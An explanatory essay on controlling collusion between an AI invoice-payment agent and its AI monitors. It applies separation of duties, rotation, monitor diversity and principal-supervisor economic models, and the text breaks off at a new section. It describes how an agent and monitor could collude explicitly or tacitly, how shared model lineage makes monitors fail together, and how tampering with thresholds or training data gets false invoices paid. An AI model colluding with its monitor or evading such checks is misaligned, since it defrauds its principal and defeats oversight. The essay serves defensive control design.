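# Separation of Duties, Rotation and Monitor Diversity as Controls against AI Collusion

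## Collusion between an AI agent and its monitor

Collusion is coordination between parties who are meant to act separately, against the interests of their principal, the person or organisation they work for. A purchasing clerk and a bookkeeper collude when the clerk orders from a fictitious supplier and the bookkeeper records the purchase as genuine. Employers have long arranged work so that one dishonest person can do little damage alone. Companies now give some of that work, and some of the checking, to AI systems, so it matters whether arrangements designed for people also restrain an AI agent and the AI model that checks it.

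Banks already use most of these arrangements. Separation of duties divides a process so that no single party can both commit a wrong and conceal it. Under *Internal Routine and Controls*, a 2015 chapter of the manual for bank examiners from the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, a loan officer should do only one of three things: make a loan, pay out the money, or accept the repayments. The two-person rule, also called dual authorisation or the four-eyes principle, requires two authorised parties to approve the same action. Some vaults, for example, open only with two keys held by different people. Rotation means changing who performs or checks a task, on a schedule or at random. The FDIC wants bank staff to be away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks, because an embezzler usually has to be present to manipulate the records and answer questions about them.

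Monitor diversity means using monitors that differ in model, training, developer or evidence, so that they fail on different cases. It has no exact counterpart among bank staff, and the nearest parallel comes from computer security. CSF Tools' *SC-29* reproduces heterogeneity, a control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under this control, an organisation uses diverse technologies so that a single flaw, such as one an attacker planted at a supplier, does not disable everything at once.

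### A company that pays its invoices by AI

Suppose a company buys from several hundred suppliers and uses an AI agent, meaning an AI system that proposes or carries out actions, to handle their invoices. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, enters it in the ledger and proposes a payment. Two monitors then examine the proposal. A monitor is a person, program or AI model that checks an agent's action and approves, blocks or reports it. Here both monitors are AI models, and the payment goes out only if both approve. The company is the principal of the agent and both monitors. The bad action in this example is a payment for goods that never arrived.

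The agent may clear false invoices without malice. A fraudulent supplier may have manipulated it, or its training may have rewarded it for clearing invoices quickly without penalizing it for clearing false ones. Researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues aims that its principal did not intend. Untrusted monitoring means using a possibly misaligned AI model to check another AI model. Both of the company's monitors are untrusted in this sense because the company cannot show that either one shares its aims.

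Commercial products already come close to this set-up. Coupa, a software company, reported in August 2026 that its payment agent had run 14 batches in its first five weeks in production. The payments totalled $20.1 million, or about $8,400 each, according to company figures in PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*. A human or a separate system still has to approve the release, and that system could well be another AI model. Ramp, which sells accounts-payable software, launched agents in October 2025 that code invoices, flag suspicious ones and give human approvers recommendations, according to PYMNTS's *Ramp Adds AI Agents for Invoice Processing*. The same vendor's software therefore prepares the payment and provides much of the case for approving it.

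Unlike the company in the example, ApprovalMax has kept the last human sign-off. Its checking agent compares a bill with the supplier's history but cannot approve, reject or change anything. The Paypers' *ApprovalMax launches AI layer for bill approvals* reports that customers had told ApprovalMax that AI should never appear in the record as having made an approval.

### What counts as collusion

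Definitions of collusion differ on whether the colluders must be seeking a gain. The *Federal Internal Control Standards*, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets for federal agencies, describe collusion as two or more employees acting together to commit fraud, waste or abuse. Economists usually add a motive. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives their standard definition as a coordinated deviation from rules or norms, undertaken to obtain an advantage at the expense of others. For AI systems, the paper uses a broader definition that requires only that agents cooperate in an undesired manner.

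*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and classification of AI risks, also defines collusion as undesired cooperation. It distinguishes collusion from conflict, in which agents with different but overlapping goals compete harmfully, and from miscoordination, in which agents fail to cooperate despite having the same goals. If each of the company's monitors leaves the delivery note for the other to check, the false invoice goes through because of miscoordination rather than collusion.

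The thinner definition suits the invoice example because it is hard to say what would count as an advantage to a language model, and the company loses the same money whether or not the model gains one. But the agent and its monitors also cooperate all day for good reasons, such as when a monitor asks for a missing purchase order and the agent finds it. The word "undesired" alone does not clearly separate this cooperation from collusion, so the definition needs the condition that the parties were meant to act separately. A company can therefore recognise collusion only if it has decided in advance which judgements each party must make alone.

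### Three histories behind the same two approvals

Suppose the company has paid a false invoice and its log shows that each monitor approved it. Quite different events could have produced that log.

The agent and the monitors may have colluded by explicit agreement, in which the agent asked the monitors to let the invoice through and they agreed, perhaps in return for a side transfer. A side transfer is anything of value that one colluding party gives another for its help. Human colluders make such agreements in secret meetings and in writing.

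Tacit coordination does without the message. Idowu and colleagues describe firms that cooperate by observing and matching each other's moves, the behaviour that economists model in markets where sellers set prices. With invoices it might develop as follows. The company scores its monitors partly on speed, and they begin to pass thinly documented invoices when the amounts are small. The agent, which learns from what gets approved, sends more invoices of that kind, and the monitors' scores rise. After a few months the habits of each side depend on those of the other, though neither ever proposed anything. (This requires systems that go on learning, or at least keep a memory of past dealings. A monitor that starts fresh with every invoice has no such history to draw on.)

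It is also possible that there was no coordination. Suppose the invoice came with a forged delivery note, and both monitors took it for genuine because they had learned from much the same documents. Each would have made this mistake even as the only monitor. This is correlated failure, in which two monitors miss the same bad action more often than they would if their errors were independent. Unlike explicit and tacit collusion, it doesn't require a collusion channel, which is a route by which an agent and a monitor can come to act together, with or without exchanging messages.

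The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Filtering messages does nothing about a forged delivery note that both monitors accept, and replacing one monitor with a model from another developer may do little if the agent can write to the replacement. The log will rarely be enough to tell coordination from correlation. Idowu and colleagues call this the fundamental challenge in monitoring AI systems, since shared training data, similar architectures or a common environment can all give a false appearance of coordination, and AI systems may leave no record of an agreement comparable to the minutes of a cartel meeting.

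The proposed audits include experiments in which the auditor replays the episode and checks whether the pattern persists when communication is disturbed or removed. As a rough guide for the invoice company, an explicit agreement should collapse once the agent and monitors can no longer exchange messages. A tacit agreement should survive that change but weaken when the company brings in a monitor that has no history with the agent. A shared blind spot should survive both changes, and should appear even when an employee submits the forged note without the agent's involvement. A cautious auditor might not rely fully on such a test, because two copies of one model could arrive at the same policy without messages or a shared past.

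Honest behaviour can also look like collusion. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) studies groups of language-model agents that vote between two options. Some of the agents may be secretly colluding, and a monitor must flag collusion without seeing the colluders' private channel.

The test episodes in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) therefore include groups that look like colluders but are not: agents that coordinate honestly in private, agents that refuse an instruction to collude, agents that openly state a preference, and groups under open cost pressure to choose one option. Each has a counterpart in accounts payable. For example, a late-payment penalty pushes every honest monitor toward approval at the same time.

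A tester must also decide whether to count every attempt at collusion or only the successful ones. Suppose the agent and the first monitor agree to pass a false invoice, and the second monitor blocks it. No money is lost, but the company still has a colluding pair handling its payments, and counting only successes would miss that pair.

### The arithmetic of a second check

A second monitor is worth having only in so far as it catches what the first one misses. Let each monitor miss a bad action with probability p. Write X = 1 when the first monitor misses and X = 0 when it does not, and define Y in the same way for the second. Each variable has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Both monitors miss exactly when XY = 1, and the mean of XY is the product of the two means plus the covariance. With correlation ρ between the misses, the covariance is ρp(1 − p), so that

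P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

| Correlation ρ | Both miss, if p = 0.1 | Both miss, if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.109% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.505% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

In the column for p = 0.1, a company with one monitor would pay 100 of 1,000 false invoices. Adding a second monitor would cut that to 10 if the two were independent, but only to 55 if their correlation were 0.5. With a correlation of 1, the company would still pay all 100.

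In the other column, where the monitors miss a tenth as often, a correlation of only 0.1 makes joint misses almost eleven times as frequent as they would be if the monitors were independent. For the weaker monitors, the same correlation slightly less than doubles them. When the individual miss rate p is small and the correlation ρ is appreciable, the joint miss rate is close to ρp. As individual monitors improve, a larger share of the remaining risk therefore comes from what they have in common.

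This kind of correlation arises without any contact between the monitors. Suppose 90% of false invoices are easy to catch and each monitor misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each monitor misses 55% of those. Suppose also that the monitors err independently within each group. Each monitor still misses 10% of false invoices overall, but both miss the same invoice 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25% of the time. This is more than three times the 1% expected if their errors were independent overall, and it corresponds to a correlation of ρ = 0.25. If the agent can tell which invoices are hard and submits only those, about 30% get past both monitors.

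If the agent colludes with the first monitor, only the second can still catch the false invoice, and the miss rate returns to 10%. If both monitors collude with the agent, the invoice goes through whatever p and ρ the company measured. Those measurements describe how the monitors err on test invoices, and monitors that err independently in tests might still act together on a real invoice.

### What divided duties take for granted

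Organizations that issue internal-control guidance for human staff openly admit this limit. COSO, the committee whose control framework FDIC encourages banks to use, promises only reasonable assurance, partly because two or more people can collude to get around a control. GAO tells agencies to separate authority, custody and accounting. At the invoice company, these would be approving a payment, having access to the money and keeping the ledger. GAO adds that this separation reduces the risk of managers overriding controls but "cannot absolutely prevent it because of the risk of collusion".

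More technical documents also acknowledge that collusion can defeat separation of duties. The FDIC observes that when two people hold the keys to a vault and guard them properly, "only collusion can bypass this control feature". Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* describes separation of duties as a way to reduce "malevolent activity without collusion", which leaves a large exception for people who do collude. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* advises organisations that require two approvals to consider rotating the approvers to reduce the risk that they collude.

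*Separation of Duties*, a Missouri Office of Administration guideline last updated in 2023, justifies dividing duties on the premise that malicious collusion between two or more authorised people is "much less likely" than one person misbehaving alone. It gives no figure, but the premise is plausible for people. A dishonest clerk has to approach a colleague, who may refuse and report the approach, and two employees with separate lives seldom turn dishonest at the same time.

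Neither reason necessarily applies to the invoice company. Its agent and monitors may share a lineage, which is the base model and training history a model descends from. Whatever led the agent to propose a false invoice could then also be present in the monitors, in which case the agent would not need to persuade them to collude.

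## The conditions collusion needs, and whether AI systems meet them

A dishonest employee who needs a colleague's silence usually has to pay for it. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models what such deals cost the employer. The model has a principal who owns a firm, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent.

### The price of a supervisor's silence

In the model, as *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) describes it, the agent's job is either easy or hard. The agent learns which before deciding how much effort to make, while the principal sees only the revenue. An agent with an easy job can therefore slack, bring in only as much revenue as a hard job would, and blame the conditions. To get full effort from an agent with an easy job, the principal has to pay a bonus, g.

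The supervisor may find proof that the job was easy or hard, or find nothing. The supervisor can hide proof but cannot fabricate it. Proof that the job was easy lets the principal avoid paying the bonus, which makes the supervisor worth hiring. But if a supervisor on a fixed salary hides that proof and claims to have found nothing, the agent keeps g and can offer the supervisor a share.

Tirole's 1986 model assumes that such a deal involves no losses, so the supervisor enjoys every unit the agent hands over. In a version from 1992 he added a loss. Let the supervisor enjoy only a fraction k of the side transfer, because hidden money is awkward to pass on and to spend. The agent will pay at most g, so silence is worth at most kg to the supervisor. To get an honest report, the principal must offer a reward r that is at least as large:

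r ≥ kg.

With g = 100 and k = 0.6, the reward has to be at least 60. If the principal offered only 50, any side transfer between about 83 and 100 would leave both colluders better off. At 60, the agent would have to give up the whole gain to match the reward.

The principal then saves the bonus of 100 and pays 60, a net saving of 40 each time the proof turns up. With k = 1, the reward would be 100 and use up the entire saving, but the principal could recover it by lowering the supervisor's salary. If proof turns up a quarter of the time, a reward of 100 is worth 25 per period on average, and a supervisor who is indifferent to risk will accept a salary 25 lower. But most people want extra pay for an uncertain income. In Mookherjee's account, the damage from collusion depends on how strongly the supervisor dislikes risk.

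The principal can also reduce g. If the bonus falls to 40, a reward of 24 is enough, but the agent has less reason to work hard. At the invoice company, g is the agent's gain when a false invoice goes through, and the proof is that the delivery never happened. Scoring the agent less generously for clearing invoices would reduce g, but it would probably also slow honest payments.

An agent can pay a supervisor to hide evidence, but it can also pay the supervisor not to look for any. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) analyse this second deal in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*. A monitor that never opens the delivery records has no proof to hide, and its report of "no discrepancy found" is literally true. They show that the principal can ignore this kind of deal if supervision is cheap and likely to produce information. An AI monitor can read a delivery note for very little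 money, but the result also requires that reading the note is likely to reveal something.

### Splitting what the supervisors know

In Tirole's model, the agent knows exactly what proof the supervisor holds, and the supervisor knows what hiding it is worth, so the two can bargain easily. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) finds that when a government splits the job of watching a firm among several regulators, each of whom would take a bribe, collusion becomes cheaper to prevent and social welfare rises.

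This is because a regulator with only part of the information does not know how much the firm would pay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one of the company's monitors sees the delivery records and the other sees the contract prices. The first monitor has proof that a delivery never arrived. Hiding that proof is worth 100 to the agent if the second monitor has found nothing, but only 30 if the second monitor has found an overcharge that will cut the payment anyway. The agent knows which is true, but the first monitor does not.

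A single monitor that saw both sets of records would know when the gain was 100. It could ask for all of it and keep 60 after the loss, so the company would have to offer 60 for a report. A monitor that sees only the delivery records can ask for no more than 30 if it wants to be certain that its demand will be accepted. It would keep 18 after the loss, so a reward of 18 is enough to make it report.

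This argument depends on the monitor wanting to be certain that the agent will accept its offer. Laffont and Martimort assume that regulators make only "safe" offers, which the firm will accept whatever its circumstances. Suppose the monitor instead asks for 100, with an even chance that the agent's gain is that large. If the agent refuses, the monitor files its report and collects the reward, r. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × r, which is more than the reward for reporting immediately whenever r is below 60. The company would have to offer the full 60 again, so it would gain nothing from the split.

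The safe-offer assumption is fairly natural for people, since an official who proposes a bribe and is refused has given the other side something to use against them. It is less natural for an AI monitor that has no job to lose and may not remember the refusal. The company could restore some of that risk by ensuring that the agent's refusals reach someone who acts on them. If the monitor lost its reward when an offer was refused, the gamble would be worth only 30, and any reward above 30 would deter it.

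The monitors must also hold different information and keep it from each other. Two monitors that read the same invoice file are not separated in this sense, even if they come from different developers. Two copies of one model can be partly separated if each reads documents the other doesn't see. A copy may predict how the other would judge a document, but it cannot know the contents of a document it hasn't seen.

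von Negenborn and Pollrich (2018), in *Sweet Lemons*, go further and let the principal create the ignorance on purpose. In their model, rules that leave the supervisor and the agent with different information can remove the harm from collusion completely. That is a theorem about parties who bargain over a gain, and so would not automatically cover a monitor that stays silent without bargaining.

### What keeps a side deal together

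Tirole treats the side deal as a contract that both parties keep. No court will enforce a bribe, so in practice something else has to hold the parties to it. Idowu and colleagues collect the conditions from economic research on cartels:

- A small group deals with each other repeatedly, and its members can observe one another's behaviour.
- The stakes are high and every member clearly gains.
- Outsiders find it hard to enter.
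- Members can detect cheating within the group and punish it credibly.
- Outside supervision is weak or fragmented.

Repetition matters because a party that cheats loses future deals. Suppose the agent promises the monitor 80 out of every 100 it gains. After the monitor has approved the invoice, the agent could keep all 100, but it would get no further deals. If it pays the monitor, it keeps 20 per deal for as long as the deals continue. Over five deals, including the present one, that also comes to 100, so paying is the better choice only if the pair can expect more than five.

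The same repetition also raises the reward the company must offer the monitor for reporting. Each deal gives the monitor 0.6 × 80 = 48, so a reward of 60 is enough to make it report a single deal. Six deals give it 288, so if reporting one deal would end all the others, the company has to offer at least 288. This is a standard repeated-game calculation rather than part of Tirole's model, which covers one round.

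Observation matters because cartel members cannot punish cheating they cannot see. This is one reason competition authorities often recommend sealed bids. In an open auction, members see at once when one of them undercuts the others. Sealed bids let that member win the contract before the others find out. A new competitor can also break up a stable group. Idowu and colleagues cite the French mobile market, where three operators had avoided selling low-cost plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, arrived in 2012. All three then launched cheap brands.

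### An AI monitor in the supervisor's place

The invoice company meets some of these conditions more fully than most cartels do. It has only one agent and two monitors. Even if it ran a thousand instances of each monitor, all the instances of a given monitor would share the same weights, the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves. An approach that works on one instance will therefore probably work on the rest, whereas a dishonest clerk would have to corrupt a thousand human reviewers one by one.

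The agent and the monitor can also observe each other easily. The agent learns within seconds whether a monitor approved its invoice, and the monitor sees everything the agent submits. Idowu and colleagues suggest delaying or aggregating this feedback and giving the systems changing pseudonyms, so that neither side can tell whether the other is keeping to an arrangement. But an agent that does not learn why a monitor rejected its invoice cannot correct an honest mistake.

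Only the company can add new monitors, so none will enter from outside to compete with the existing ones. But the company can add one whenever it likes, and far more cheaply than a country can license another mobile operator.

Repeated dealing is harder to assess. The agent and monitors may process hundreds of invoices a day, but a monitor that the company resets after each one has no memory of who owes it a favour. Still, a reset changes less than replacing an employee would, because the monitor keeps the same weights. If it was disposed to let a certain kind of invoice through yesterday, it still is today.

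Punishment is probably the condition the company meets least. The monitor could punish the agent by rejecting its honest invoices, though the rejections would show up in the log. The agent has a weaker threat. It might slow the monitor down with badly prepared paperwork, but this would work only if the monitor were trying to keep its speed score high. But collusion needs punishment only where one party has a reason to break the deal, and two systems with the same aim may have none.

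The assumptions about pay fit even less well. Tirole's supervisor earns a salary, dislikes risk and can turn the job down, and none of this is true of an AI monitor. Its nearest equivalent to a wage is the numerical reward used in training, which developers raise for behaviour they want and lower for behaviour they don't. This reward costs the company nothing, and the monitor needs no extra pay for bearing risk. Cost is the difficulty in rewarding people, but with AI models the difficulty is whether the reward has any effect, since a model whose training has ended may not respond to the promise of a score at all. In a simulated market that Idowu and colleagues describe, collusive pricing fell almost to zero as the penalty for it rose, but the sellers were small programs that kept learning from every round.

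It is also unclear what k would be between two models, since they have no cash to hide. A favour, such as approving the next invoice too, might pass between them without any loss, and it would look like any other approval in the log.

The assumption that a supervisor cannot invent proof also does not automatically hold for language models. A model can make up a discrepancy as easily as it can overlook one, so rewarding reports would encourage false alarms. To prevent this, the company would have to reward only reports that point to a record it can check itself.

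### When the monitor wants the agent to succeed

In Tirole's model, the supervisor doesn't care whether the agent gets the bonus, so the bribe is the only reason to keep quiet. The following calculation extends the model and does not appear in Tirole's work. Suppose the monitor values each unit the agent ends up with at α. Tirole's case is α = 0, and at α = 1 the monitor values the agent's gain as much as the agent does.

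If the agent hands over a side transfer t, it keeps g − t. The monitor's payoff from silence is then

α(g − t) + kt = αg + (k − α)t.

When α is smaller than k, a larger transfer makes silence more attractive, and the most the agent can offer is worth kg, as before. When α is larger than k, a transfer wastes value that the monitor would rather leave with the agent, so the best transfer is zero and silence is worth αg. The company's reward must therefore be at least g times the larger of α and k.

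| α | Value of silence with no side transfer | Reward needed, with g = 100 and k = 0.6 | Reward needed if side transfers are impossible (k = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The right-hand column is the worrying one for the company. If the company blocks every side transfer, a purely selfish monitor will report for almost no reward, but blocking them makes no difference to a monitor with α = 0.8. An investigator looking for a payment or a returned favour in that case would find none. If the monitor doesn't value the reward, no amount will make it report.

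The calculation doesn't give α for any real pair of models, though experiments on loyalty between models provide relevant evidence. Common training doesn't determine α either, because two copies of a model can have "the same objective" without sharing interests. If each copy pursues its own score, collusion still requires a bribe, and each might report the other for a reward. If both pursue the same outcome, such as the supplier getting its money, one copy's success is also the other's, so neither needs a bribe.

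### Human measures carried over to AI

In January 2026, Idowu and colleagues reviewed the measures that authorities and organisations use against human collusion and proposed a counterpart to each for multi-agent AI systems. They cite experiments by others but do not test their own mapping. Research on untrusted monitoring has adopted some similar measures.

| Measure among people | Proposed counterpart for AI systems | Difficulty |
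|---|---|---|
| Fines, bans and prison | Lower training reward; loss of tools, memory or access to valuable work | Finding the component responsible |
| Leniency and rewards for informers | Immunity for the first agent to report; bounties; agents that only watch for collusion | False reports |
| Monitoring and audits | Logs of messages, actions and memory; audits, some of them random | Agents may learn to evade the detector |
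| Market design | Simultaneous moves, limited messages, a mix of models | Less useful cooperation |
| Governance | Separate teams for running and overseeing agents; staged release; human power to shut agents down | Too many decisions for people to review |

Leniency programmes have a strong record against cartels of firms. In 2016 the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers €2.93 billion, but MAN escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. These programmes work by making each member afraid that another will confess first. An AI version would need agents that respond to this fear, or at least to the incentive behind it. Idowu and colleagues also point out that a model may have learned a collusive habit without any internal representation of it as collusion, in which case it would have nothing to confess. If the bounty for informing were generous, agents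 could take turns colluding and informing on each other to collect it.

Punishing the right party is difficult for a related reason, which the paper calls the attribution problem. Investigators can trace a human cartel to specific decisions by specific people, but they can rarely say which weights or which part of the training produced a neural network's behaviour. The invoice company needs less evidence than a court would, because it can replace the agent and both monitors without establishing guilt. But unless it knows what to avoid in the replacements, they may have the same fault.

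AI systems also lack a stable identity, because anyone with access to a model can easily copy it, reset it or alter it slightly. Idowu and colleagues imagine a developer whose "Model A" has a bad record and who releases "Model A.1" with 1% of its parameters changed. It is unclear whether the record should carry over. On an open marketplace, where strangers supply the agents, such changes could make bans nearly useless. A company that chooses its own models is in a better position, provided that it records which version handled each invoice and its supplier tells it about any changes to the model.

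The remaining obstacle is telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation. Penalizing every sign of coordination could make agents too cautious to help each other with legitimate work. For new uses of AI, there may also be no record of normal behaviour to compare against. Accounts payable is easier than most cases because the company can eventually find out whether the goods arrived.

These measures can also interfere with each other. A company that stops its agent and monitors from exchanging messages removes one way for them to collude, but it may also leave them unable to report collusion. The company would have to keep a separate channel open from each of them to someone who can act on a report.

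## Dividing duties among agents, monitors and people

Accountants add a fourth duty, reconciliation, to the separation of authority, custody and accounting. Someone else compares the record with the bank statement or the stock on the shelf. A cashier who pockets $500 leaves a gap between the till and the books. A cashier who also keeps the books can alter them to hide the gap, but otherwise needs the bookkeeper's help. When the work is divided, a second operator also often catches honest mistakes that the first one missed, a benefit the Missouri Office of Administration lists alongside preventing fraud.

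A designer can work out the division for any process as follows:

1. List every step, including rare ones such as adding a supplier or changing a supplier's bank account.
2. Take the steps two at a time and work out what one dishonest party could do with both, if everyone else were honest.
3. Mark each pair that would let that party commit a wrong and also hide it.
4. Give the steps in each marked pair to different parties, and set the software's permissions so that neither party can perform the other's step.

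Control AC-5 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, requires much the same. In the text reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties*, an organisation documents which duties need separating and then defines system access to match. AC-5 leaves the choice of duties to the organisation, so most of the work is in the second and third steps.

### From signatures to permissions

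In a paper-based system, only vigilant staff enforce the separation of duties. A clerk has to notice that a voucher lacks a signature and refuse to process it, and auditors find out later whether anyone did. A computer can reject every unsigned voucher, but Sandhu (1990) observed in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* that someone first has to work out how to state the rule.

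*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protecting data. One of them, separation of privilege, is to prefer locks that need two keys. The designer can give the keys to different people, organisations or programs, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock.

Processing an invoice takes several actions, so protecting it takes more than a single access control. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson published a model of what businesses, as opposed to armies, need from computer security. Nash and Poland describe its two central mechanisms in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*. In a well-formed transaction, staff can change the ledger only through approved programs that keep it consistent. Under separation of duty, different people carry out different parts of an operation.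 One of the model's nine rules requires the system to keep a list of which users may use which programs to change which data, and to refuse everything else.

Static separation, the simplest scheme, ties each job title to one kind of action. Nash and Poland illustrate it with an accounts office in which clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. Real offices are more flexible. When invoices pile up, an idle purchasing officer enters some too, but never verifies one that he or she entered. Nash and Poland therefore propose a dynamic rule, under which users may act on an invoice only if they are authorised for that type of action and have done nothing else to that invoice.

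To enforce this rule, the system gives each invoice a label with a space for every type of action. After someone completes an action, the system writes that person's name in the space. Before anyone takes another action, it checks whether that person's name is already in another space. Sandhu's design works similarly. If Tom prepares a cheque voucher and Dick approves it, Tom cannot then issue the cheque, because his name is already on the voucher. Fraud would take two clerks and a supervisor. If a system checks only job titles and allows officers both to enter and to verify invoices, it cannot stop one officer from doing both to the same invoice.

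Rules can also be too strict. At lunchtime, the only person available to approve an invoice may be barred because they signed it at an earlier step, and Nash and Poland warn that staff will then borrow a colleague's password. Their remedy is to let another authorised person repeat the earlier step and take responsibility for it, so that the original signatory can do the later one. Sandhu would also let the second person take over the signature without repeating the work. This shortcut would be a poor choice for AI monitors, because it would leave an approval in the name of a monitor that never read the invoice, even though reading it would take the monitor very little work.

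The invoice company probably doesn't need dynamic separation. It can start another instance of a monitor in seconds, so it has no lunchtime shortage and can bar the agent from ever approving anything.

### The conflict matrix for the invoice company

The company has five duties to allocate. Proposing means entering the invoice and requesting payment. Approving is the monitors' decision on that request. Paying means holding the bank account credentials. Logging means keeping the ledger and the record of who did what. Reviewing means comparing payments afterwards with bank statements and the warehouse's delivery records. Each cell in the table below describes what a dishonest party could do if it held both duties.

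| | Approving | Paying | Logging | Reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposing** | Clear its own false invoice | Change the bank account after approval | Replace the forged document on file | Pass its own invoice in the review |
| **Approving** | | Pay without any invoice | Record a check that never took place | Confirm its own bad approval |
| **Paying** | | | Record a different payee | Report that the bank statement matches |
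| **Logging** | | | | Hide a wrong that someone else commits |

A party that proposes, approves or pays can help move money out of the company, and a party that logs or reviews can hide the transfer. Six of the ten pairs of duties combine a way to move money with a way to hide the transfer, so they clearly meet the test in the procedure. For example, a party that both pays and logs could send $8,000 to a fraudster and record a payment to a genuine supplier.

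The case for separating any two of proposing, approving and paying is less clear-cut. A party that proposes and approves can get a false invoice paid, but an honest reviewer could still find it afterwards. The company should separate these duties anyway, because it may never recover the money.

A party that handles both logging and reviewing could hide a theft for anyone who can commit one, even though neither duty involves moving money. A company could combine the two duties if it worries only about wrongdoers acting alone, but it should separate them if it worries about collusion.

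A useful measure of the arrangement is the size of the smallest group that could pay a false invoice and keep it hidden. If all five duties are separate and an honest payment program releases money whenever both approvals are present, that group consists of the agent, both monitors and the reviewer. If one monitor also does the reviewing, three parties are enough.

Paying and logging require no judgement, so the company does not need an AI model for either. A short program can release the money once it finds both approvals, and another can add entries to a log without being able to change old ones. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend keeping protection mechanisms small and simple so that people can inspect them line by line, which nobody can do with a language model. The reviewer could be a person outside the accounts team who has no access to the agent or the monitors.

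Rare steps can undo this separation of duties. Sandhu gives the example of a supervisor who creates an account and later approves cheques for it. The equivalent in accounts payable is adding a supplier and then approving its invoices. The name of whoever added the supplier is in the supplier's file, not on the invoice's label, so the system has to compare the two records to detect the conflict before it accepts the approval.

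Some companies will not have enough parties to assign each duty to a different one. Missouri's guideline calls for compensating controls, such as more auditing, where one party has to hold all the roles.

### Duties that come with an AI monitor

Once a program makes the approval decision, whoever can change the program can change the decision. Sandhu wanted separate programs to prepare, approve and issue a payment, with duties also separated in writing, maintaining and installing them, so that no programmer could modify all three. Some of his contemporaries argued that a single program could handle every step, provided that its programmer did not also run it.

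Read literally, that rule is too weak, because it would let one programmer modify two of the three programs. Someone who controls the preparing and approving programs can get a false voucher paid even if nobody has tampered with the issuing program. The company should therefore apply the conflict matrix to its systems and to the people who maintain them.

An AI monitor can also change in ways that an ordinary program cannot, which adds duties to the list.

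| Duty | What its holder could do | Who should not hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Training the monitor | Teach it to pass a certain kind of false invoice | Whoever builds or runs the agent |
| Setting its threshold | Let more invoices through without changing the monitor | Anyone whose performance rating depends on fast payment |
| Writing its instructions | Tell it to skip a check for certain suppliers | Anyone who can add suppliers or submit invoices |
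| Holding its logs | Erase the evidence of these changes | Anyone with one of the other duties in this table |

The threshold is easy to overlook. Suppose the monitor gives every invoice a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the company blocks anything above 0.4. The company therefore blocks a false invoice that scores 0.45. An accounts manager with a backlog then raises the threshold to 0.5, and the company pays the next false invoice that scores 0.45. Testing the monitor again would show nothing wrong, because it has not changed. The company can trace the cause only if the log records the threshold used for each decision.

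Training can create an unplanned conflict. If the company uses old approved invoices as examples of good ones, the agent that prepared them has helped to train its own monitor. Any false invoice that slipped through would train the monitor to accept similar ones. Someone other than the agent should choose and label the examples, preferably after checking which goods arrived. The person who tests the monitor should not be the person who trained it. Missouri's guideline similarly assigns development and testing to different people.

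The rule about logs comes almost directly from AC-5. According to its guidance, the staff who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions. The same reasoning applies to whoever sets a monitor's instructions and threshold, because these determine which payments get through, much as access controls determine who gets into a system.

### Separation in name only

A company can fill in the whole matrix with different names and still have very little separation, partly because the roles may share components. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism is to minimise what users share, because every shared mechanism is a potential path for information between them. A shared component can also give one person control over two roles that look separate.

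| What two roles share | What can go wrong | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One fault can affect both roles | The model version and lineage behind each role on the day of the payment |
| Platform | The roles can exchange information through common memory or files, and one administrator can alter both | Which storage each role can read and write, and who administers it |
| Credentials | The system cannot tell which role acted | Whether one key appears in the log under two roles |
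| Operator | One person or supplier can change both roles | Everyone who can edit each role's instructions, settings or software |

Suppose an engineer maintains the instructions for both the agent and the first monitor in a company repository. She has no rights in the payment system, so its list of permissions looks fine. AC-5's guidance warns that violations can span several systems, and an assessor who checks the systems one at a time will miss this one. It is better to start with a person or an account and list everything they can do across all systems.

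Nash and Poland's label also needs more detail when the users are AI systems. They objected to checking job titles because one officer could perform both actions and still pass. Checking individual names has a similar weakness with AI models, since two instances of one model can have different names. If the label recorded the model lineage, operator and credential behind each action, the system could refuse a second approval from the same lineage. The company would have to keep this information up to date, because a supplier's update might move two monitors onto the same base model without changing either product's name.

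Lists of permissions can be wrong, so the assessor should also attempt forbidden actions in a test copy of the system. These should include using the agent's key to submit an approval or change a threshold, and using the account of the engineer who writes the monitor's instructions to delete a log entry. Each attempt should fail and be recorded.

Two roles that share a platform or supplier will not necessarily act together, and a company can rarely avoid all sharing. Two monitors on one cloud platform may be separate enough if neither can reach the other's files and different people administer them. But when the assessor counts the smallest group that could pay a false invoice undetected, roles that one person or supplier controls should count as one party. If a single vendor supplies and maintains the agent and both monitors, the group shrinks from four parties (the agent, the two monitors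 and the reviewer) to two (the vendor and the reviewer).

### The cost of dividing work among AI agents

Dividing work can also make AI agents behave worse, even when none of them colludes. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with a single agent running on the same model, using 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with ethical behaviour.

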